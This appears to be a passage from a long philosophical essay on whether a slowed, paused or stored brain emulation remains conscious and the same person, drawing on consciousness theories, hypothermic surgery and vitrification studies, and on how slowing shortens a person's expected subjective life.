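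Seth thinks an algorithm might miss fine timing, as well as the brain's electromagnetic fields and the drift of chemicals between its cells. A computer can simulate all of these, at least approximately, but he denies that simulating a thing is generally enough to produce it, since a simulation of rain, for example, doesn't make anything wet.

Ruth's program includes simulated time, though not clock time. If one of her neurons normally fires three milliseconds before another, it does so in the emulation too, and every delay and rhythm in her brain keeps its proportion to the rest. Only the absolute rate is lost, and Seth gives no reason to think that this matters in itself. Dyson's cold creature would live a hundred times more slowly than its original, but it would be alive and exist in continuous time, so it should satisfy Seth.

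The point about flow is weaker than it first appears. An experience of something doesn't generally need to share its properties. Seeing a red tomato doesn't turn anyone's brain red, and a process that moves in steps might produce an experience of smooth change. Seth mentions the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea that each moment of experience has thickness, because it includes what has just happened and what is about to happen. Ruth's state includes both. When she hears the last note of a tune, activity from the earlier notes is still there, and so are her expectations about what comes next.

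Whether the rainstorm comparison holds depends on what sort of thing consciousness is. A simulated storm isn't a storm, but a computer that simulates a game of chess is playing chess, because chess consists of moves and not of wood. Seth accepts this about chess, and he accepts that a simulation would produce consciousness if consciousness were a computation. He objects, fairly, that people assume that it is one without argument. His objection leaves open whether experience is more like rain or chess, and neither side has a decisive way to settle it.

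The commentaries on Seth's article mostly dispute how much consciousness depends on life. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to base it on predictive processing, the theory that brains work by constantly predicting their inputs. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, points out that most of the properties Seth describes might not be unique to living things. For instance, if continuous timing is the important property, an analogue machine could have it without being alive. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, expresses doubt that anybody can place convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness.

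Similar criticism has come from outside the journal. Ruffini, in *Computation & Consciousness*, traces the dispute to an ambiguity in the mathematical meaning of "computation". *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, a post on Schwitzgebel's newsletter, reviews the leading scientific proposals for what consciousness requires, such as sharing information widely within the system or monitoring its own states. An ordinary computer could seemingly do most of these in principle. Seth calls biological naturalism a minority view and acknowledges that he might be wrong.

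Even if he is right, his argument applies to Ruth at human speed as much as at a thousandth of it, since her program ignores clock time in both cases. So it isn't really an objection to slowing. An operator who accepted it would have a reason not to emulate her on a digital computer at all, but no reason to run her faster.

But some of the alternatives that Seth discusses would change what slowing and pausing could do. Consciousness might need analogue hardware, which computes through the physics of its components rather than with digital numbers. Those components have their own rates, so an operator couldn't slow them down just by slowing a clock. Or consciousness might need what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, in which a program can't be separated from the particular hardware that runs it. The operator then couldn't copy Ruth to a disk and give her machine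 to somebody else, which is the source of almost all the savings from running people in shifts. And if electromagnetic fields are the physical basis of experience, as some theorists propose, the speed of the hardware could matter directly, because the fields around a circuit depend on how quickly its currents change.

### A theory on which no ordinary computer is conscious

Integrated information theory (IIT) rules Ruth out for a different reason. Its originator, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies a conscious experience with the pattern of causes and effects within a physical system, provided that the system as a whole constrains its own past and future more than its parts do separately. The theory's measure of this is called integrated information. It depends on how the physical parts act on each other, regardless of what program they are running.

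Seth explains that, according to IIT, a network whose signals only pass forwards has no consciousness, while one with the right physical loops has some, whatever it is made of. A brain is full of such loops. In an ordinary computer, the simulated neurons may form loops, but the transistors that simulate them are connected differently. In 2024 Findlay and colleagues applied IIT to a very small stored-program computer that simulated an even smaller network. The two were functionally equivalent, but by IIT's measures only the network formed a single whole.

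Slowing a computer's clock doesn't change how its transistors are connected, so under IIT Ruth would lack experience at every speed. A machine built with the same physical connections as her brain might be conscious. Supporters of IIT hold that silent neurons can contribute to an experience as long as they are able to fire, so this machine might still have an experience while paused if it remained ready to respond. A copy of its state on a disk would not, because it would lack the connections.

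IIT is unusually precise about what would be sufficient for consciousness, and unusually controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated in 2014 that a large grid of simple logic gates that does nothing anybody would call thinking could have more integrated information than a human brain. Tononi accepted the result and concluded that the grid would be conscious. Most people take the result as a reason to doubt the theory. In 2019 Doerig and colleagues raised a different problem, the unfolding argument. Over any limited period, a network with loops can be replaced by a larger one without loops that gives the same responses to the same inputs. According to IIT, the first network is conscious and the second is not, but no experiment that relies on what subjects say or do could distinguish them.

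Supporters reply that the theory starts from the nature of experience rather than from behaviour, so a machine behaving like a conscious person isn't evidence that it is conscious. Anyone who accepts this would conclude that Ruth experiences nothing during her day, however the operator schedules it.

### Keeping up with the world

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was a functionalist, but he thought that speed was essential to intelligence. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he imagines two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one, he suggests, could be made of beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world, and he says that for this reason alone, one might call it "literally a mind" but not the slow one.

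If Ruth ran at a thousandth of human speed, she would be very bad at controlling a robot, because her program would complete only about four steps in the time a cup takes to fall off a real table.

But Dennett says that speed matters only relative to the events the mind has to deal with, and that nothing mysterious happens above some critical speed. In a universe where those events unfolded a hundred times more slowly, he writes, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. Slowing the outside world would have the same effect as speeding up the machine, "if that made sense". It does make sense for somebody in a simulation. Ruth's cup falls a thousand times more slowly than a real one, and she catches it as often as she ever did. Dennett's examples are all machines that control physical bodies, but his reasoning doesn't seem to depend on the bodies being physical.

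Dennett's argument therefore puts a condition on slow running, much like the first condition for Ruth not noticing. The argument concerns intelligence more than experience. In the essay, Dennett set the question of consciousness aside and accused John Searle, who denied that running a program could ever produce a mind, of confusing intelligence with consciousness.

Dennett wrote about speed mainly because he suspected that digital computers might never be fast enough. He cited the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, a hundred thousand times more than the parallel computers of the day. Dennett thought the figure could be far higher if the molecules inside each neuron also compute, and that perhaps only living tissue could then be fast enough. The supercomputer El Capitan is already more than a thousand times faster than Sejnowski's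 estimate. If the molecules do matter, an emulation could still run slowly in its own simulated world, where it wouldn't need to keep pace with outside events.

### Does ordinary experience come in pieces?

Experiments can partly test Seth's claim that experience flows. If human perception consists of separate moments, people's experience already feels continuous without being continuous.

"Is Perception Discrete or Continuous?", a 2003 paper by Rufin VanRullen and Christof Koch, reviewed the evidence on whether we perceive the world continuously or in snapshots. The evidence included a version of the wagon-wheel illusion. Wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards because a spoke can move almost to the next spoke's position between one frame and the next. Some people see the same reversal in steady light, without a camera, if they watch a rotating pattern for long enough. In later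 experiments, VanRullen, Koch and a colleague found that the illusion was strongest when the pattern repeated about ten times a second, which is roughly what one would expect if the visual system took a dozen or so snapshots per second.

Kline, Holcombe and Eagleman proposed another explanation in 2004. They showed people two identical patterns side by side, moving together. Usually only one appeared to reverse at a time, whereas both should have reversed together if the brain took snapshots of the whole scene. They concluded that the brain's detectors for forward and backward motion compete, and that the wrong ones occasionally win.

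Other evidence comes from brain waves. In 2009, Busch, Dubois and VanRullen flashed faint lights at people while recording the electrical activity of their brains. Whether someone saw a flash depended partly on where a rhythm of about seven cycles per second was in its cycle just before the flash. In 2015, Samaha and Postle found that people with faster alpha waves (around ten cycles per second) were better at telling two quick flashes from one. That would fit a brain that takes more snapshots when its rhythm is faster. But in 2022, Buergers and Noppeney tested for the same relationship using both flashes and beeps, and found evidence against it.

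Michael Herzog and his colleagues have proposed that experience comes in much longer pieces. In their experiments, people see a pair of vertical lines with a tiny sideways offset, followed immediately by a pair with the opposite offset, but report seeing a single pair that looks almost straight. A magnetic pulse to the visual part of the brain can change which offset dominates, even several tenths of a second after the lines have gone, so the brain must still have held the two offsets separately. In a 2019 study, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog used streams of moving lines and found that people couldn't help combining offsets that fell within the same window of up to about 450 milliseconds. If the second offset came after the window closed, people could report the two separately.

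In Herzog's two-stage explanation, the brain processes what it sees continuously and unconsciously, in fine detail, and from time to time produces a finished conscious perception. When somebody watches a ball roll past, each perception includes the ball's smooth motion as well as its colour, so nothing has to keep moving in their consciousness between perceptions.

If Herzog is right, the feeling of flow is not evidence that experience is continuous, and that part of Seth's argument fails. But the findings on discrete perception are still disputed. Even the strongest version of the theory doesn't include anything like a pause, because neurons keep working between one perception and the next. A person who perceives in snapshots can miss a flash that falls between two of them, but Ruth can't miss anything while the operator has paused her, because nothing happens in her world.

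An experiment of this kind also could not detect slow running from the inside. If Ruth took part in one in a simulated laboratory, she would see the wheel reverse at the same number of turns per simulated second and would combine the same pairs of lines, whether each trial took half a second or half a century of clock time.

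## Is the person who resumes after a pause the same person?

Suppose Ruth is conscious while she runs. The operator pauses her at noon, halfway through a word, and resumes her a thousand years later. The person who resumes finishes the word, remembers Ruth's breakfast and answers to her name. She is exactly like Ruth, but it doesn't follow that she is Ruth. In *The unimportance of identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the difference with two white billiard balls, which are qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same ball).

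Whether a pause ends one person and starts another depends on what has to continue for someone to survive, and on the kind of pause. If it does, an operator running humanity in shifts loses about 8,000 people a day and replaces them with new people who have false memories. In the mildest case, the operator stops Ruth for one second, keeps her state in working memory, and resumes her on the same processors. For a thousand-year pause, the operator moves her state to disk, copies it to new disks about 200 times, and wakes her on a machine built long after she stopped. If she lives one day at a time with 2,700 years between days, she goes through that sort of pause about 29,000 times in eighty subjective years.

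| What has to continue | One second, in memory | A thousand years, on disk | A life of one-day spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and character | Same person | Same person | Same person |
| The capacity for consciousness | Same person | Probably a new person | Probably a new person each day |
| The machine | Same person | New person | New person each day |

The length of the pause does not by itself change the answers in any row. A thousand-year pause would get the same answers as the one-second pause if Ruth were still in working memory and the machine were intact.

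It is also hard to argue that a pause in itself ends a person. If Ruth runs at a ten-thousandth of human speed on a shared processor, she pauses 864 million times in each day she experiences, for almost a second each time. Even at human speed, there are tiny gaps between her computational steps. Anyone who thinks that a total stop ends a person has to either conclude that no digital emulation survives from one step to the next or specify how long a stop has to be to end a person.

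### Memory and character

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) analysed survival in terms of relation R. Ruth today is directly connected to Ruth yesterday if she remembers something she did then, carries out something she intended then, or keeps a belief or trait she had then. The connection is strong if the number of such links is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life. Overlapping chains of strong connections make up continuity, so an old woman can be continuous with a child whose days she has forgotten. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Identity Is Not What Matters* (2005) summarises identity as relation R holding without branching and with its normal cause.

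Clock time isn't part of the definition. One step after the pause, Ruth has all the memories, plans and habits she had one step before it. People lose more during an ordinary night's sleep, because they forget their dreams and much of the previous day.

The requirement of a normal cause is more troublesome. In a human, the normal cause is the continued existence of a living brain. In an emulation, it is presumably a program that reads a stored state and computes the next one. A one-second pause fits that description, but copying the state two hundred times and moving it to a new machine fits it less well. Parfit thought that any cause would be enough. He argued that someone with artificial eyes still sees, even though the cause is abnormal, because what matters about sight is the effect.

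An older puzzle by Bernard Williams counts against the whole approach. Someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, and that a surgeon will first erase your memories and give you somebody else's. Most people would still dread the torture, which suggests that they expect to experience it even without their memories or character.

### The stream and the capacity

In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, Dainton and Bayne start from Williams's puzzle and conclude that people survive through the flow of one experience into the next. Dainton defends this view at length in his 2008 book *The Phenomenal Self*. He argues that we can easily imagine surviving the most dramatic changes to our minds as long as our streams of consciousness continue.

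But the stream stops every night in dreamless sleep. Consciousness has breaks where we don't normally think the self has any, which Sam Coleman, another philosopher, calls the bridging problem. Dainton's solution ties survival to the capacity for consciousness. A sleeping brain has that capacity because it would produce experience if something woke it.

Ruth in working memory is like the sleeper, since restarting the clock is enough to wake her. No stimulus can make a disk on a shelf produce experience. Somebody has to build a conscious system by loading a petabyte of data into thousands of processors. Dainton and Bayne also allow a second-order capacity, which something has if it will regain the ordinary capacity when left to itself under normal conditions. An automatic timetable that reloads Ruth might qualify if the whole data centre counts as the thing left to itself. But it would be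 strange if she survived when a timer started the loading and died when an engineer started it. Similarly, if a drug briefly disabled the part of a patient's brain that makes her conscious, few people would say that her survival depends on whether her brain recovers by itself or a doctor injects the antidote.

Ruth may not need the capacity if the operator stops her in mid-thought. When she resumes, her experience of the second half of the word includes the first half as having just happened, as it would have without the pause. If a stream of consciousness is made of such overlaps, hers has no break at noon. Stopping her in dreamless sleep would be riskier, because no experience then spans the pause, yet the engineering advice was to end each spell while she sleeps. Dainton could reply that the new machine only produces an experience that seems to join the old one. It is unclear what evidence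 could decide between those descriptions.

### Bodies, machines and a watch on a bench

Animalists hold that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal does. *Personal Identity and the Self* discusses the standard objection that a person could apparently survive a brain transplant, even though the animal would stay behind. For an animalist, Ruth was never the human being whose brain was scanned, however the operator runs her. Whether she, whatever she is now, survives a pause is a separate question.

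The nearest equivalent for an emulation would be to identify her with her machine. This is very implausible when emulations run in shifts, because it implies that a million people who take turns on one machine are all the same person. John Locke imagined a similar case in the 1690s, in which one body had two separate consciousnesses, one active by day and the other by night. He thought they would be two persons.

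Animalism also gives no reason to think that stopping is always fatal. Scientific American's *Buying Time in Suspended Animation* describes organisms that can stop their essential life processes, sometimes for several years, and then restart them. Few people would say that the revived creature is a new animal.

Philosophers have long argued about whether anything can stop existing and then exist again. Suppose a watchmaker takes a watch apart, leaves the pieces on a bench for a week and puts them back together. The customer surely gets the same watch back. Either it existed all week as scattered parts, or it went out of existence and returned. Locke's principle that one thing can't have two beginnings of existence rules out the second possibility.

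The principle is less compelling to anyone who thinks that persisting through time is much like extending through space, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* describes it. Indonesia is one country even though sea separates its islands, so perhaps Ruth can be one person even if centuries separate the days when she runs. Other philosophers believe that a person is wholly present at each moment, and they need to explain what connects the Ruth of one century to the Ruth of another if she doesn't exist in between.

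The comparison with the watch is imperfect because the watch keeps its parts. After a thousand years, none of the hardware that held Ruth at noon is left, so her case is more like melting the watch down and making another from the drawings. If a person is more like a process than an object, an adjourned chess game is a better comparison. The players write down the position and whose move it is, then continue the next day on a different board. Nobody doubts that it is the same game or thinks it matters where the game was overnight.

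### Patients whose brains fall silent

Human brains sometimes come close to a complete pause. To repair the aorta where it arches over the heart, surgeons may have to stop the patient's circulation. At normal body temperature this damages the brain within minutes, so they cool the patient first, a technique called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest.

Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 109 patients as they cooled. On average, the activity broke up into bursts separated by silence at 24.4 °C, and the recording went flat at 17.8 °C. The temperature at which it went flat varied so much between patients that only cooling below 12.5 °C, or for more than 50 minutes, guaranteed a flat recording.

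The bursts look a little like batch running. *The human burst suppression electroencephalogram of deep hypothermia* examined 11 patients and found that their bursts became shorter and weaker as they cooled, but kept the same mixture of frequencies. The patients were under anaesthetic, so this is not evidence about interrupted experience.

The surgeons are interested in how well patients recover. A 2013 review by Ziganshin and Elefteriades, also titled *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, describes 394 patients at Yale whose circulation stopped for 10 to 66 minutes, or 31 on average. After operations on the first part of the aorta and its arch, 2.2% died and 3.1% had strokes. The morning after her operation, one 78-year-old woman spelled Elefteriades's surname forwards and backwards.

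For *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues sent questionnaires to 45 Yale patients with mentally demanding jobs. The 29 who replied had gone without circulation for an average of 27.4 minutes. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change", they rated themselves 3.01 on average, and their relatives, mostly spouses, rated them 3.00. A comparison group of 21 patients who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest rated themselves 3.09. Patients who had done badly may have been less likely to reply.

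Formal tests find more damage. *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (Hughes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 170 patients four weeks after surgery and found a deficit in about 40%, at every temperature used. A drop of one standard deviation in any of five areas counted as a deficit, which made it more likely that chance variation would be counted. The study also had no comparison group without circulatory arrest. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* (Chau, Friedman and colleagues) had such a group, and found deficits in 11 of 29 patients with arrest and 13 of 33 without it, so the surgery may have caused more of the damage than the arrest did. Elefteriades, who favours the technique, took part in this study and the other two from Yale, but this one at least used test scores from before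 and after the operation.

The case report *Neurologic Recovery after Prolonged Circulatory Arrest in Surgery for Aortic Dissection* describes a woman whose circulation stopped three times, for a total of 91 minutes. Four months later, her overall cognitive functioning was within the normal range, though her attention was moderately impaired.

These patients come back with their memories and characters largely intact, and their families treat them as the same people. A theory that implies they died in the operating theatre would need very strong support. Their recovery also suggests that memory is stored in the brain's structure and survives without continuous electrical activity, both of which emulation requires.

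But the brain hasn't completely stopped. Its cells remain in place, and at 18 °C its metabolism still runs at 12% to 25% of the normal rate, according to Ziganshin and Elefteriades. In research listed by Stanford Health Care, brains kept extracting oxygen and producing carbon dioxide during the arrest. Scalp electrodes detect the combined activity of large numbers of neurons, so they can miss smaller signals. Some patients still have activity the electrodes can detect when their circulation stops. Only 60% of those Stecker and colleagues studied were electrically silent by 18 °C or after 30 minutes of cooling, and Yale's surgeons cooled people to 18 or 19 °C over 30 to 40 minutes. Dainton's theory can easily account for all these patients, because they keep what he would call at least a second-order or slightly defective capacity for consciousness. Their cases don't settle what he should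 say about an emulation stored on a disk.

### Brain tissue turned to glass

Cold can stop activity in brain tissue much more completely if no ice forms. Ice tears the connections between neurons. To avoid this, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) replaced much of the water in mouse brain slices with chemicals that harden into a glass, as described in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*. They cooled the slices to −196 °C and stored them for between ten minutes and seven days. Molecules in the glass no longer move around, so the chemical reactions that continue in a cold patient stop.

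After the team rewarmed the slices and washed out the chemicals, the neurons became active again on their own and received spontaneous signals as often as neurons in fresh tissue. Repeated stimulation could still strengthen the slices' synapses, which neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. At one well-studied connection, stimulation raised the response to 138% of its starting level, compared with 158% in fresh slices. The difference was not statistically significant, but with seven or eight slices in each group, the test could easily miss a real difference. Some cells had also become harder to excite.

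German and colleagues then tried whole mouse brains, still in the skull, and stored them at −140 °C for up to eight days. About one attempt in three gave usable tissue. The team did not revive any mice. They cut the rewarmed brains into slices for testing, and such slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours even if they were never frozen. They did not test whether memories had survived. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports similar recovery in small clusters of lab-grown human brain tissue, with preliminary evidence that they could last more than a year in storage.

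The experiments come closer than surgery to a true pause, and they show that some brain tissue can restart from its structure alone. But the same tissue stops and restarts, so the experiments resemble leaving Ruth in the same memory chips with the power on. None of them resembles copying her onto new disks and scrapping the old ones, which is the case where the theories of identity disagree most.

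### Older copies and second copies

So far the operator has resumed Ruth from exactly where she stopped. Suppose instead that her machine breaks down at noon and the last saved copy is from midnight. If the operator has a record of every input she received after midnight, it can rerun her from the saved copy and reach the same noon state. She will then have lived through breakfast twice but will remember it only once. Without the record, the operator can only resume her from midnight, and she will have no memory of the twelve hours before the breakdown.

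Parfit describes an ordinary version of this. Some sleeping pills leave a person awake for an hour but later unable to remember the second half. The person who wakes the next day is continuous with the one who took the pill, but during the forgotten half-hour, Parfit says, he is on a branch line that will end when he falls asleep. Most people would take such a pill without much fear, and losing a morning by being restored from a copy seems comparable. However, the sleeper's brain lived through the lost half-hour and may keep some trace of it, while the restored Ruth has no trace of her lost morning. The loss also grows with the age of the copy. Restoring Ruth from a copy made twenty years earlier would erase every friendship and change of mind since then, and to the older Ruth that would be much closer to death than to a forgotten morning.

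Resuming two copies creates the opposite problem. If the operator loads the noon state into two machines, each resulting person is as continuous with Ruth as a single resumed person would have been. They can't both be numerically identical to her, because they aren't identical to each other, and within minutes they are having different thoughts. Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival. By his argument, Ruth's relation to each of the two contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, so she has no reason to regard the double resumption as death.

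David Lewis tried to preserve the connection between identity and survival. On his view, as Parfit explains it, two people existed from the beginning and shared their earlier stages. So when Ruth ate breakfast, two people were eating it, although nobody could have told at the time that there were two.

The alternative is to say that a person survives only if there is no branching, which makes Ruth's survival depend on what happens to her spare copies. She survives if only one is ever resumed, but not if somebody finds another in a vault and starts it, even though nothing about the first has changed. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give an example in which a second continuation appears three minutes late, and for emulations the delay could be thousands of years. This is a good reason to agree with Parfit that whether the resumed person is Ruth and whether Ruth should worry can have different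 answers. An operator who wants to avoid the problem can keep spare copies for repairs and never run two at once.

### When does a pause become a death?

An operator might stop Ruth without deciding when or whether to resume her. During the pause, she experiences no more than she would if she were dead.

Doctors distinguish a temporary loss of bodily functions from death by whether the loss is reversible. The model statute that most American states follow defines death as the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. A surgical patient in circulatory arrest has no heartbeat, no breath and often no detectable brain activity. NYU Langone Health's *Conscious Awareness During Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* describes the condition as biologically mimicking clinical death. The patient is still alive, however, because the surgeon can restart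 these functions.

"Irreversible" can mean that nobody is able to restart the person or that nobody is going to. In organ donation, doctors may declare someone dead a few minutes after the heart stops, when resuscitation might still work but they have agreed not to attempt it. That death may be irreversible only in the second sense. Ruth could likewise remain restartable for millions of years without anyone restarting her. She isn't dead in the first sense as long as a usable copy exists, but whether she is dead today in the second sense may depend on a decision that somebody makes in ten thousand years.

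The first meaning fits an emulation better. Under it, her state during the pause depends on what the operator has kept, and the chance that the operator never resumes her is a separate worry. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a similar standard for people frozen after death. By his standard, a person is truly dead only when the brain has lost so much of the information that made up their memory and personality that no technology could ever recover it.

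By that standard, switching Ruth off doesn't kill her, and neither does storing her for a million years, provided repairs keep pace with decay. Wiping her last copy does kill her. The case is harder if the last copy is encrypted and the operator destroys the only key. All her data is still on the disks, but nobody can run her again unless someone breaks the encryption.

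## What does a slowed life lose for the person living it?

Ruth can lose a great deal even if neither slowing nor storing her kills her. At a thousandth of human speed, she lives through less than nine hours in each calendar year, during which the operator might lose a war, make a fatal mistake or stop caring about her. How much she loses depends first on whether we should measure her life in the hours she experiences or the years that pass outside.

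### A one-hour headache that lasts six weeks

Suppose Ruth, an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed, has a headache that lasts an hour by her simulated clock. Almost six weeks pass outside the simulation. Most people who have written about such cases would call it a one-hour headache.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) propose in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that where the length of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They acknowledge that they don't argue for this principle, but illustrate it with an emulation sentenced to four years in prison. At a thousandth of normal speed, Ruth would serve 4,000 clock years if the court meant subjective years, but only a day and a half of her own time if it meant clock years. Subjective time here depends on the speed of the brain's basic operations, not on how fast time seems to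 pass. A stimulant may make an hour seem longer, but it probably doesn't change that speed much.

*Experiencing time, and pain*, a 2020 blog post, gives one of the usual arguments for the principle, which starts from the idea that how bad a pain is depends only on what it is like to have it. The fast and slow headaches are exactly alike to Ruth, so they are equally bad. Tomasik (2011) argues in *Sentience and clock speed*, a forum discussion, that if a program takes 20 steps to produce some happiness, those steps matter equally however quickly the machine runs them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that running a computation in half the time produces the same amount and quality of experience.

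Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), thinks people are too confident that the felt length of an experience affects how good or bad it is. He starts with ordinary cases in which time seems to drag. Believing that a six-minute pain lasted only five minutes doesn't make it any less bad, so if felt length matters, the experience itself must differ. One theory is that time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts are racing.

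Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, and an experience with more frames feels longer. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter. A mind with continuous experience might have only one frame however long it suffered, which would make eight hours of pain no worse than a second. Frames could matter if we were unconscious between them, since packing them closer together would fill more of each minute with pain. But then the extra clock time spent in pain would make it worse, rather than the number of frames.

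Neither theory distinguishes between Ruth's two headaches, because her thoughts and her kitchen slow down together and the headache has the same number of frames at either speed. Mogensen's argument about a woman he calls Simone is closer to Ruth's case. Probes record all of Simone's neural activity from birth to death, and people later use the recordings to simulate her life, once in under an hour and once over decades. Many people feel that these lives must be equally good, because they feel the same from the inside.

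Mogensen replies that to say two lives feel the same throughout, we have to decide which moments to compare. If we compare the lives by clock time, then five minutes after the start, one Simone is a child and the other is a newborn baby. Comparing them at the same subjective age assumes that subjective time is what counts. Allowing any one-to-one matching of moments is too permissive. A mind with almost no memory might feel a constant pain for one second or for two. We can match every moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment 2*t* of the longer one, and the mind couldn't tell any matched pair apart. Yet two seconds of pain are surely worse than one. Mogensen also rejects the argument from computation. Like Seth, he points out that the standard theory of computation ignores how long each step takes, which he regards as a gap in the theory.

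The two-second example is less of a problem for emulations. Two seconds of Ruth's pain take 20,000 steps and one second takes 10,000, so the steps can't be paired one to one, whereas each step of her fast headache pairs with exactly one step of her slow headache. Mogensen could answer that steps are an arbitrary unit, since a program with steps half as long wouldn't double her pain. That's true, but simulated time would still distinguish one second of pain from two, and it would be the same in both headaches. This answers the counterexample, though it doesn't prove that clock time is irrelevant.

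Counting clock time also has strange consequences. Suppose Ruth shares a fast processor and runs in short bursts. If she feels nothing between bursts, her headache fills about an hour of clock time, spread over six weeks. If she runs on a small processor that never stops, it fills the whole six weeks. Counting clock time would mean that the second machine causes about a thousand times as much suffering, even though both do the same calculation over the same six weeks. It would also mean that one pleasant evening on the second machine is worth months of pleasant evenings on the first, even though each evening takes the same amount of computing. Subjective time seems the better measure, although Mogensen is right that its defenders have often just assumed it.

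If so, a year at a thousandth of human speed holds a thousandth of a year's good or harm. Eight billion people running at that speed live eight million subjective years per clock year. At a millionth, they live only 8,000, as many as a small town does at normal speed. Running people more slowly takes less computing per clock year because they live less subjective time. If Ruth runs at a thousandth of human speed and a doctor outside takes an hour to cure her headache, she suffers for another 3.6 seconds.

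### How long before somebody switches her off?

Losing 999 years out of every thousand wouldn't matter much if the years never ran out. But suppose each clock year brings the same small chance *h* that something ends Ruth for good. Her chance of lasting *t* years is then close to *e*<sup>-*ht*</sup>, and while she lasts she gains subjective time at the rate *s*. Her expected subjective life, meaning the average over all the ways things might go, is

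$$\int_0^\infty s\,e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{s}{h}$$

With a yearly risk of one in ten thousand, she can expect 10,000 clock years at any speed. Her own time is another matter:

| Speed factor | Expected subjective life | Clock time for 80 subjective years | Chance of completing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 years | 80 years | 99% |
| 10^-1 | 1,000 years | 800 years | 92% |
| 10^-2 | 100 years | 8,000 years | 45% |
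| 10^-3 | 10 years | 80,000 years | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10^-6 | 3.7 days | 80 million years | practically none |
| 10^-10 | 32 seconds | 800 billion years | practically none |

Ruth's risk of death per subjective year is *h*/*s*. At a thousandth of human speed, that is about 10%, roughly what people face in their late eighties. At a millionth, she has nearly one chance in four of dying within a subjective day. To give her eighty subjective years on average at that speed, the operator would have to keep the risk down to one in 80 million per calendar year, and no human institution has lasted long enough to demonstrate a risk anywhere near that low.

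Grace wrote that "immortality looks a lot like dying" at speeds like the one in the bottom row, which is the middle of Hanson's range for the slowest emulations. If the economy supporting such a mind lasts a thousand years, the mind will experience about three seconds of it and then experience whatever replaces it.

Running Ruth in batches doesn't increase the subjective time she can expect. A pause adds no subjective time but leaves her exposed for as long as it lasts, so running at human speed for a millionth of the time gives the same expected total as running continuously at a millionth of human speed. With one-day turns 2,700 years apart, her place in the queue makes a small difference. People at the front can expect about 4.2 days and those at the back about 3.2, but the average is still 3.7.

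The operator could also reach the average of 3.7 days per person by giving a few people full lives. Suppose it lets each group of 8,000 people live for eighty years before waking the next group. In the 10,000 years it can expect to have, it gets through about 125 of the million groups, so a million people live full lives and nearly eight billion never wake. An operator that wanted to treat people equally would give everyone the few days, but many people might prefer a lottery for a whole life.

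### When the risk isn't constant

Some dangers arise only while Ruth is running, such as a software fault that corrupts her or a murder inside the simulation. If these kill her at a rate *k* per subjective year, her expected subjective life is *s*/(*h* + *ks*). When outside dangers are negligible, this is close to 1/*k*, and slowing her does not shorten it.

The outside risk could also fall. If it were one in ten thousand a year for the first thousand years and zero afterwards, Ruth would have a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely, and she would lose much less by being slow. Bostrom and Shulman think advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable, partly by making exact copies of minds committed to enforcing a constitution. A superintelligence that had already defeated every rival might be safer than any government in history.

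But they also warn that a society of fast digital minds could have wars and revolutions at digital speed. Hanson thinks emulations will typically run at a thousand times human speed. If such a society had one upheaval per hundred subjective years, it would have ten per clock year. Ruth, at a thousandth of human speed, would go through 27 of them in each day she experienced. If each had a 1% chance of destroying her, she could expect to experience less than four days of life, the same as at a millionth of human speed in a calmer world.

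Nobody knows what *h* would be, which makes the average misleading. Suppose it is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. At a thousandth of human speed, Ruth would expect one subjective year in the first case and a hundred in the second, so the average is about fifty. An operator could truthfully quote her that average even though there is an even chance that she can expect only one year.

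### Hanson's ghosts

Hanson's slow retirees depend on a world that much faster emulations control. On Overcoming Bias, he describes them as literally closer to death in subjective terms, because civilisation is unstable and they experience less time before it might collapse. He compares them to ghosts. They have less wealth, status and influence than working emulations, and they are slow to answer or organise themselves. They make poor allies and occasionally hurt people who deal with them, so it is usually sensible to ignore them. Since speed costs money, an emulation whose career and investments go badly can slow down repeatedly, until the only further step is erasure.

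At a thousandth of human speed, Ruth would be a million times slower than a typical worker in this economy. If she took ten seconds to ask a question, the worker would wait nearly four subjective months to hear the end of it. Recording the question wouldn't help much, since the worker's job might no longer exist by the time Ruth had listened to the answer.

Slow people have one financial advantage, since interest accumulates in clock time. Savings that grow by 2% a year double in 35 years, which is less than two weeks of Ruth's life. If faster people continued to respect her property, she could become very rich and then afford to speed up. But she would be relying on thousands of years of laws that she had almost no part in making.

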